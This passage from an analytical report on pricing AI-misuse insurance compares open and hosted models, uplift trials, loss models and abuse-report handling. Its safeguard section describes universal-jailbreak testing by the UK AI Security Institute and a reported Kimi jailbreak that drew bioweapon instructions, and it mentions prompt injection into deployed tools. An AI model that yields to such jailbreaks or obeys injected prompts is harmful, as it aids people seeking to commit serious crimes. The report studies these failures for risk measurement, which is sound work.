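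These numbers are weak evidence about today's criminals. Poe and FlowGPT offer ready-made access to hosted models, so projects found there will mostly use hosted models. Someone who runs an open model at home has no reason to advertise it. Even if the services were a random sample, there are only seven, so the true share running on closed models could be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%. The open models of 2023 were also much weaker than the best closed ones.

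The study also shows that a provider can disable criminal services by withdrawing the model they run on. Three of the six services on OpenAI models used its older Davinci models, which lacked the safety training of GPT-3.5. Hosted access had therefore given criminals an unrestricted model without a download. All three services stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, but FreedomGPT was still available that March. Some customers of the closed services presumably switched to others, so the retirement may have prevented less crime than the closures suggest.

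Studies of image models suggest the opposite. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 model variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Most were small add-ons that adapt an open model to one person's face. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

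Hawkins and colleagues hand-labeled 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, using each variant's name and description. Of these, 2,083 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Variants meant to depict a real person made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. The timing suggests that the release of a better open model contributed, though Civitai's own growth may have too.

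The researchers didn't generate any images, and nobody can count the ones people made with downloaded variants. A download might lead to no images or to thousands, and not every image would be sexual. The study covered only downloadable models, so it can't show that offenders prefer them to hosted ones. Casper and colleagues cite separate reports that altered open models have become the most common tools for making sexual images of children.

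More recent reports describe criminals using both open-weight and hosted models. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks examined two underground chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that asked an open-weight Qwen model for commands to run on infected computers. But the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so a host could have detected the requests. The espionage campaign and the data thefts that Anthropic described the same year all involved its own hosted model, which is expected because a provider's threat reports cover the use it can see.

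### The Grok images

The clearest case of large-scale harm from a hosted model began at the end of December 2025. The social network X had built Grok's image editor into its site. A stranger could take a photograph from somebody's post, turn it into a sexualized image and circulate it on the same network (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). From a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

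Hosting made this misuse easier. A Civitai user who wanted images of a new person had to gather photographs and train an add-on, while a Grok user needed one photograph and a short request. Grok's replies also appeared publicly on X, where they already had an audience. An insurer that gave xAI a discount for hosted access would have rewarded it for controls that hosting made possible but that xAI mostly hadn't used.

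But xAI could still limit the service, as it did in January, while the developer of a downloadable model couldn't have changed copies people had already downloaded. At the earlier estimate of 6,700 images an hour, each day of delay added about 160,000 images. Hosted access should therefore count in a provider's favor mainly when the provider has effective limits from the start or adds them within hours.

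Grok's users also left records that could identify them. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to make sexual images of children. xAI was also being sued over Grok at the time. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI trained Grok on its own abusive output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The two states' cases are unresolved, so they don't yet show what an insurer would have to pay.

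### More harm but fewer claims

People harmed by misuse of a downloaded model have a harder time finding someone to sue than those harmed by misuse of a hosted one. When Grok's own account posts an image on X, it is clear which company's model made it. An image made on a home computer may have involved the developer of the base model, the person who made the add-on, the site that shared it and the user. Kapoor and colleagues write that nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of "undressing" websites but not the developers of the image models the sites used.

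The fraud example shows how far harm and claims can diverge. The hosted provider paid for 5% of the harm. Suppose the developer of the open model pays for only 0.5%, because few victims can trace a fraud to it:

| | Hosted model | Open model | Open relative to hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm involving the model | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 | 4.0 |
| Harm the release added | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 3.0 |
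| Provider's share of harm involving the model | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Provider's expected loss | $50,000 | $20,000 | 0.4 |

A liability insurer would charge the open developer 60% less, while a regulator who wanted the premium to reflect added harm would charge it three times as much. The developer's liability also doesn't follow marginal risk exactly, because a victim who can trace a fraud to the open model may sue even if the criminal could have used another model.

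The low premium might not last, because harm from an open model can continue for years. A flaw that causes $10,000 of harm a day would cause $120,000 in total if a hosted provider fixed it after 12 days. If the model were open and its harmful use halved every six months as people moved to newer models, the total would be about $2.6 million. A quarter of that would come after the first year, possibly under a later policy.

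A change in the law could also make old releases more expensive for their developers. If courts began to hold developers responsible for misuse of downloaded models, an open developer could stop publishing new models but couldn't reduce the use of copies already in circulation. A hosted provider facing similar liability could tighten its controls or leave the market. An insurer covering several open developers would face accumulation risk, since one ruling could raise the expected cost of all their past releases.

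### What a fair comparison would need

An analyst would have to compare open and hosted models of equal capability to find out how much the form of release matters. Otherwise the comparison might only show that stronger models do more harm. But models can match in one ability and differ in another. The US government's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking, but similar to the older GPT-5.2 overall. A study of cyberattacks should therefore match models on hacking, and a study of fraud should match them on an ability closer to persuasive writing.

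The models would also need equal usage, or at least a reliable measure of it. Hosted providers can count requests, but the public figure for open models is usually downloads, and one download may serve a student for an afternoon or a company for years. Companies that host open models could supply request counts, but an analyst would have to estimate private use, perhaps through surveys.

Finally, the analyst would need to correct for detection bias, because investigators probably trace harm from hosted models at a higher rate than harm from open ones. The analyst could estimate both rates by giving investigators test cases whose origin the analyst knows and counting how often they name the right model. Real criminals may hide their tools better than the people who prepare the test cases, which would make these estimates too high.

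Some releases come close to a natural experiment because the developer first offers the model on its own servers and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's capability doesn't change when the weights come out. A rise in harm traced to the model would therefore be fairly good evidence that making it downloadable increases harm, as long as similar models that stayed closed showed no such rise over the same period. Most such rises would take more than a few weeks to appear, because criminals need time to adapt a model and victims need time to notice the harm.

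## Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards

Harm from a released model can take months to come to light, but a developer or an outside tester can examine the model before anyone has misused it. Capability evaluations and safeguard tests both produce scores that an insurer could use. A more capable model may let more people commit a crime that used to take an expert, and may make each crime more damaging, so a capability score bears on how many people could commit the crime and how severe the losses would be. A safeguard score bears on how many attempts get past the safeguards, and therefore on how often losses occur.

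Neither score predicts losses by itself. Suppose the imaginary provider again faces 2,000 fraud attempts a year, and each fraud costs $50,000. Its model is either weak, adding 0.01 frauds per attempt that gets through, or strong, adding 0.05. Its safeguards let through either 10% or 50% of attempts.

| | Good safeguards (10% get through) | Poor safeguards (50% get through) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2 frauds, $100,000 | 10 frauds, $500,000 |
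| Strong model | 10 frauds, $500,000 | 50 frauds, $2,500,000 |

A weak model with poor safeguards causes as much harm here as a strong model with good ones. An insurer would charge five times as much to cover the strong model as the weak one if premiums depended only on capability, and a fifth as much if they depended only on safeguards.

Developers also tend to put their best safeguards on their most capable models, much as banks buy the most security. If every provider had one of the two $500,000 combinations, neither score would correlate with losses, even though improving either score would reduce losses.

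### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

The easiest way to measure capability is to ask the model questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about practical problems in virus research. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model did better on this test than 94% of expert virologists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Testers can rerun such questions on every new model, but the scores measure only the model's answers, not what a person could do with them.

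In an agent task, the model gets software tools and a goal, and the tester records whether it reaches the goal. Some tasks are single hacking puzzles and others are simulated attacks on whole networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Success rates based on ten attempts are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the second attack runs from about 7% to 65%.

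Agent tasks can also become too easy to help an insurer rank models. The UK AI Security Institute's narrow hacking tasks are rated at up to 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones.

A human uplift trial comes closest to measuring added harm. People with and without the model attempt the same task, and the difference between the two groups' results is the model's contribution. Trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them, and most concern biology.

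### What people achieved in the trials

The most realistic biology trial found that access to AI models made little difference to novices' performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the work itself. The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

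Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

The partial results favored AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

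Trials done on a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and computing tasks from eight biology benchmarks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them. A model's own score can therefore overstate what its users achieve, even on tasks done entirely on a computer.

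The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect for written laboratory protocols. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The largest trial assessed the quality of a model's instructions separately from the model's benefit to users. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. A pool of 67 experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

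In a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, Gupta and colleagues found that an Amazon model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks. They counted uplift as material only if a rating rose by at least 10% of its scale, by more than chance would explain, both for new plans and for revisions. The model did not meet this rule for chemical attacks, although experts judged the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans to be at least as good as an expert's. The rule makes false alarms less likely but could miss a model that helps only people who start without a plan. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

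| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI, compared with public tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Complete three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | The same | A typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.4 times as likely to succeed (0.74–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computing tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
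| Transformer, on the UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Write a feasible protocol | Almost five times as likely |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Write an attack plan | Material uplift in one of four domains |

AI improves people's success much less in laboratory tests than in on-screen tests, and an insurer that confused the two effects would make a large error. The loss chain counts only successes that wouldn't have happened without AI. If AI makes success 4.16 times as likely, it adds 3.16 successes for each one that people would have had without it. If the true figure is 1.4, it adds 0.4, about an eighth as many.

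The laboratory result is still weak reassurance about today's models. It comes from tests of mid-2025 models, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that current ones can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A biological catastrophe would probably come from a few unusually able and determined people, and we can learn little about them from how the average novice performs.

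For hacking, the evidence about human users is thinner. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people using AI in a live hacking contest. Participants with little hacking experience but strong AI skills scored competitively, while those with moderate hacking experience and little AI skill solved few problems. People who are good with AI may also be better programmers, which could explain part of the difference. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a beginner and found that an AI agent made it easier to get started. Neither study was a randomized trial.

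Human trials may also matter less for hacking than for biology. Many teams in the contest planned to work alongside the AI but ended up handing it whole tasks. An attack on a network takes place entirely on computers, so an agent that can complete one needs little from its user beyond a target. Its score on a simulated attack is therefore a better measure of the harm it could do than a biology score is, though a real network may have defenders who respond.

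### From benchmark scores to expected losses

A score is not an amount of money, and the usual way to turn one into the other is to ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. The project, led by the research organization SaferAI, estimated annual harm for each kind as

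*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

They first used crime data and case studies to estimate these four factors for a world without useful AI. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each of several steps, because failure at any step ends the attack. To find out how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task, they used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

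Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The scenario had ten factors and each benchmark had five selected tasks, so each expert made 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer then drew thousands of random values from their ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of annual harm.

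An invented ransomware example shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $51.5 million | 2.57 |

Small increases in the success rate of each step compound. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 46% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time. Raising each step to 50% raises the total to about 3%. Expected harm more than doubles even though no factor in the table rises by more than half.

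Errors build up in the same way. If each of the four multipliers could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined multiplier could be off by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. That puts it between about 1.1 and 5.8, so AI adds somewhere between $3 million and $96 million of harm a year. But an expert who overrates AI's help with one factor probably overrates it with the others. If all four errors go in the same direction, the combined multiplier could be off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, which puts it anywhere from 0.5 to 13. To preserve such links, Murray and colleagues took all the factors in each random draw from the same expert.

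The human experts' estimates varied a great deal. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they had both kinds of estimate, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

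In the models, AI raised risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Estimated risk fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts left out rare, very expensive outcomes that the baseline included. The largest increase was in phishing, but that result rests mostly on the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI, because neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. An insurer could still use the exercise to find the factor the experts disagree about most, and collect data on that factor first.

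Their method also assumes that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, so it leaves out safeguards. It estimates the harm to society from all attackers, whichever provider's model they use. To price insurance for one provider, an insurer would also have to estimate how much of that harm involves the provider's model and how much of it the provider would pay for. In the invented example, AI adds $31.5 million of harm. If 10% of that comes from people who use this provider's model and get past its safeguards, and the provider pays for 5% of the harm they cause, its expected loss is about $157,000. A safeguard test would help estimate the 10%, but the insurer would also need to know which models criminals choose.

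Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add the form of release to a similar calculation. They multiply the harm by a number that is 1 for a public API, less than 1 for vetted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They chose this number and the other inputs by their own judgment, for illustration. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if everyone agreed that a model would raise cybercrime by 1%, the added harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, a thirtieth of the central estimate.

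Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too weak for a numerical estimate. They are probably right, given how much the trial results differ, but this leaves the potentially largest losses unquantified.

### How well safeguards hold

Safeguard tests usually report either how much effort an expert needs to defeat the safeguards or what share of harmful requests the model answers. In the best-known test of the first kind, the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to comply with most of the harmful requests it should refuse. Finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort on the later system. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI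 Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

How much a 40-fold increase in the effort needed to defeat a safeguard reduces misuse depends on how many would-be offenders are willing to make that effort. Suppose 60% are willing to spend ten minutes and 5% are willing to spend about seven hours. The increase then cuts the share who succeed by a factor of 12, not 40. If someone publishes a method, others can use it with hardly any effort, and the share could return to 60% until the provider responds. An insurer would therefore need to know how long a provider takes to close a known gap as well as how long an expert takes to find one.

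The 40-fold figure also applies only to biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The UK AI Security Institute found that protection varied greatly with the provider, the kind of request and whether the model had open weights. A provider could earn a discount for its biology safeguards even if most of its claims were for fraud committed with its models. The institute adds that a model's compliance with a request may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't measure whether the answers are accurate or usable by a novice.

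User reports can differ considerably from expert test results. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. The answers to many of the benchmark questions also have legitimate uses, so a model could give them without any failure of its controls. The user reports and expert tests are compatible if safeguards block openly dangerous requests well but allow ordinary laboratory questions that a weapon maker would also ask.

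Refusal rates are easier to fit into the loss chain because they are already percentages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's first open-weight model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, so 11.1% get through. The company tested its own model, and users who download Beam can remove its refusals. Even with a hosted model, an offender can ask again, so the share of offenders who get through would differ from the share of requests that do. If every request had an independent 11.1% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 69% of the time. In practice, some kinds of request may always fail and others may nearly always work, so the average could be too high for one kind of misuse and too low for another.

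Refusing more requests can also hurt honest users. Beam complies with 81.5% of harmless requests. A provider could improve its refusal score by refusing almost everything, so a rating should include both the refusal rate for harmful requests and the compliance rate for harmless ones.

Results also depend on what the tester counts as harmful. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, took 13 education-related incidents from two incident databases and used a language model to write 65 unsafe requests based on them. Three of Meta's Llama Guard models, which filter unsafe requests, caught only 48–51% of them. Most of the requests were about cheating on schoolwork, which those filters may not be designed to stop. The result is little evidence of how well they would block malware, but it shows that a filter with a good general score can miss about half the unsafe requests in a particular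 setting.

### Whether scores forecast harm

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, appear to give evidence that scores don't forecast harm. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children, and gave each one a single main cause:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organizations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
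| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behavior or a technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

They conclude that tests of a model can't by themselves anticipate the harms to children that news reports and lawsuits most often document. That is plausible for many of their cases. A teenager can become dependent on a companion chatbot over several months without any single reply breaking a rule, so a test that scores one reply at a time can miss the harm.

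Despite its title, the study can't show whether benchmark scores predict incidents, because it doesn't use benchmark scores. Jiao and colleagues also didn't fit a statistical model or record which provider's system was involved in each incident, so their data would look the same even if the systems with the worst scores had caused most of the incidents.

Assigning each incident a single main cause also makes tests look less relevant than they may be. Students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial app to make fake nude images of classmates. Jiao and colleagues class this as malicious use because that was the most immediate cause. But they note that the app placed no restriction on images of identifiable minors, which a safeguard test would have revealed at once. Many of the 297 misuse cases could be similar. The two people who classified each incident agreed only moderately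 about causes, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue more generally against relying on tests done before release, because a tester examines a model once, while its users and attackers keep changing. They note that criminals inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025, a problem that appears only once a tool is in use. They also cite the rise in recorded AI incidents, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. This rise doesn't show that tests fail, because use of AI grew quickly over the same period. Their argument supports repeating the tests after release, and an insurer could require this during the policy year.

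Tests are useful before loss data exist because they can cover a model as soon as it is released. For biological weapons, there may be no losses to study until it is too late. But this doesn't establish how large a discount a provider should get for a good score. Multi-factor authentication did extremely well in studies of individual accounts but had one of the weakest links to insurance claims. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks nearly everything in a test could have little effect on losses if offenders switch to another product.

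### What a validation study would require

To find out whether scores predict losses, researchers would have to record the scores first and count the losses afterward. An independent tester would apply the same tests to every provider's product as customers receive it, including the filters, and publish a forecast for the coming year. People who didn't know the scores would then trace harms to products and correct for differences in detection. The order matters because a test built from past incidents, like Kong's, will fit those incidents, so it has to be checked against new ones.

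The researchers should also test whether adding the two scores improves on a forecast made from usage alone. Among web hosts, company size explained most of the differences in abuse, and the number of users may do the same among AI providers. If adding the scores doesn't reduce the forecast's error, they have no value for pricing, even if the tester measured them carefully.

An insurer can use scores to rank providers correctly and still set the wrong premiums. Suppose two providers have equal usage, and the insurer forecasts 20 frauds at one and 80 at the other, but the actual numbers are 40 and 60. If it set premiums in proportion to the forecast, it would charge the riskier provider four times as much as the other, even though that provider's losses were only 1.5 times as high.

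The small number of providers would limit the study, as it limits every comparison between them. With ten observations, a correlation between scores and loss rates has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.36 with 30 observations. Researchers could get to 30 by treating each product and each kind of misuse separately, but these observations would not be fully independent because products from one provider share staff and filters.

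An experiment within one provider would avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose a tester finds that a provider's old filter lets through 40% of attempts at fraud and a new one lets through 20%. The provider then applies the new filter to a random half of its accounts. If the test predicts losses well, those accounts should cause about half as many losses as the rest, and the earlier calculation suggests that 74 losses in total would be enough to detect this difference. If losses were only 10% lower, the insurer would know that the test greatly overstates the filter's value. Offenders who moved from one half to the other would distort the result, as they would in an experiment with identity checks.

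No such experiment is possible for biological weapons, but researchers could test an earlier step in the chain. They could repeat the laboratory trial with several models whose scores on biology questions differ widely, and see whether people get further with the higher-scoring ones. Testing six models with 153 people each would require 918 volunteers, and each volunteer would spend eight weeks in the laboratory at the pace of the 2025 trial.

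## How providers handle reports of abuse

Even good safeguards let some misuse through. The harm depends partly on how quickly the provider learns of the misuse and how it responds. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI had found a group using ChatGPT to run a fake dating service, which targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. At 300 victims a month, each day OpenAI delayed closing the accounts would add ten more, if the scammers couldn't continue without ChatGPT.

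### From arrival to outcome

A report of abuse can come from a user, a researcher, a victim or the police. OpenAI accepts flags inside ChatGPT and reports through a web form, and it also employs investigators who search for scams. Anthropic likewise combines its own detection with user reports, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). After a report arrives, a careful provider acknowledges it, sorts it by urgency (triage), acts on the account or the model, keeps the offender from returning, tells the police or other companies, and publishes an account of the case. An insurer could measure something at each step:

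| Step | What to measure | Public today? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Reports received per million users | Counts of reports, for the EU |
| Acknowledgement | Share of reports answered, and how fast | No, but outsiders can test it |
| Triage | Backlog, and age of the oldest serious report | No |
| Action | Median time to act; share of reports acted on; share of bans reversed | Partly |
| Return | Share of banned offenders who open another account | No |
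| Notice to others | Reports to child-protection bodies, police and other providers | Mostly child-protection reports |
| Publication | Days from discovery to a public account | Only for cases the provider chooses to publish |

Victims probably send few of the reports, because they rarely know which model an offender used. A provider could therefore answer every report within an hour and still miss most of the fraud committed with its model.

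### What the published times and counts mean

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI publishes the median time it takes to act on a notice. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the figure for a broad category, such as the protection of minors, is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. Suppose three subcategories have medians of 0, 2 and 200 hours, and 90% of the notices fall into the slowest. The published figure would be 2 hours, although at least 45% of the notices took 200 hours or more.

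If the median covers only reports that led to action, ignored reports may not affect it. To test for this problem, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent reports through OpenAI's EU form. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the single response it received. The reports concerned content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, which is mostly not misuse. They also all came from one account, so a single fault could explain all 19 failures, and OpenAI may have acted on some of the reports without replying. Still, the test cost almost nothing and measured how often reports went unanswered, which the official figures omit.

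Slow or incomplete answers are common at larger platforms too. KPMG reviewed audits of big online services under the same law and found that 43% of them gave a negative opinion on whether the service told people promptly about its decisions and how to contest them. An insurer can't yet easily compare AI providers with these services. Maynard has combined the EU reports of 33 large services for the second half of 2025, but none is a stand-alone chatbot.

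Counts of actions are as easy to misread as times. OpenAI records two actions when it removes a post and closes the account behind it, and it counts warnings to users as suspensions. Outsiders can use Anthropic's figures to look for wrongful bans. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*. It therefore reversed about 3% of the bans that were appealed and 0.1% of all bans. These low rates could mean that Anthropic rarely bans the wrong person, or that few wrongly banned people appeal and Anthropic rarely reverses its decisions.

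Senders who count their own reports can supply the missing total needed to calculate how often platforms act on them. Point de Contact, a French group that EU rules recognize as a "trusted flagger", sent online platforms 29,640 notices in 2025, and the platforms removed 97% of the material, according to Better Internet for Kids. This shows that platforms usually act on notices from experts, who presumably report only clear cases. They may act on a much smaller share of reports from ordinary users.

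### Child-abuse reports and intimate images

The longest public series concerns the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child-abuse reports. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it, though they don't have to look for it. OpenAI's reports have risen steeply:

| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
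|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), and those for 2026 from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. From 2024 to 2025, reports grew 79-fold but the pieces of content in them only 23-fold. Much of the increase in reports therefore came from OpenAI putting fewer pieces in each one. The rest could reflect more users, more image uploads, better detection or more abuse. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that its count includes follow-up reports.

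A report helps only if investigators can use it. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority of them from Amazon. Amazon had found the abusive material in data it collected for training models, and its reports, unlike those from other companies, did not contain enough about the source for NCMEC to act on. An insurer who used the number of reports to measure misuse would have rated Amazon the riskiest provider because of images that its customers had nothing to do with. The share of reports that NCMEC can pass to the police would be a better measure, but NCMEC would have to publish it for each AI provider.

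The law now sets a deadline for removing nonconsensual intimate images, and an insurer could check whether a provider meets it. Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The act covers AI-generated images of real people. India shortened its limit from 24 hours to 2 in February 2026.

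The American deadline applies mainly to sites where users publish material. It clearly covers a social network like X, but perhaps not a chatbot that shows an image only to the person who asked for it. The deadline also limits how long an image stays up, not how many images a model makes. At Grok's estimated rate in January, users could produce more than 320,000 images in the 48 hours allowed for removing the first one. A record of meeting the deadline would therefore be some evidence of the harm per image but little evidence of the number of images.

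### Moonshot's six weeks of silence

Some reports concern a weakness in a model rather than a particular offender. *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, left a warning about a jailbreak unanswered for six weeks. The researcher Peter Garrigan said he could get Kimi to explain how to develop biological weapons, make sarin gas, write malware and carry out assassinations. On October 1, the day after Rosanes's article appeared, Fox News reported in *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026) that Moonshot had opened an internal investigation and was in direct contact with Garrigan.

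Six weeks is not long to repair a flaw. Google's Project Zero, which searches for software vulnerabilities, normally gives companies 90 days before publishing the details. But a company can acknowledge a warning in a day. Moonshot did not reply, so the researcher could not tell whether anybody was working on the problem, though somebody may have been. Neither article links the flaw to an actual attack. Garrigan added that US models have similar problems, so the case is better evidence about how Moonshot handles reports than about how its models compare with others.

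A faster reply might also have achieved little. If the silence ended in late September, the warning reached Moonshot in mid-August, after it had published the weights of Kimi K3 and could no longer control the downloaded copies. How an open-weight developer handles reports matters most before release, when outside testers' reports can still lead to a fix in every copy.

Rosanes points out that cyber insurance policies and policies covering errors in technology services do not yet address failures of this kind. An insurer could require the provider to acknowledge serious warnings within a few days and record what it did about them. The insurer could verify both from dated messages without judging how dangerous the reported flaw was.

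### When a provider knows about a violent user

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. The company closed her account but didn't tell the police. OpenAI has said that its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that the conversations did not then meet it. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

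Victims' families and the province have sued. British Columbia's suit, filed in San Francisco on September 21, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. OpenAI said after the attack that it had changed its referral rules and would now report such an account. The suit alleges that the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

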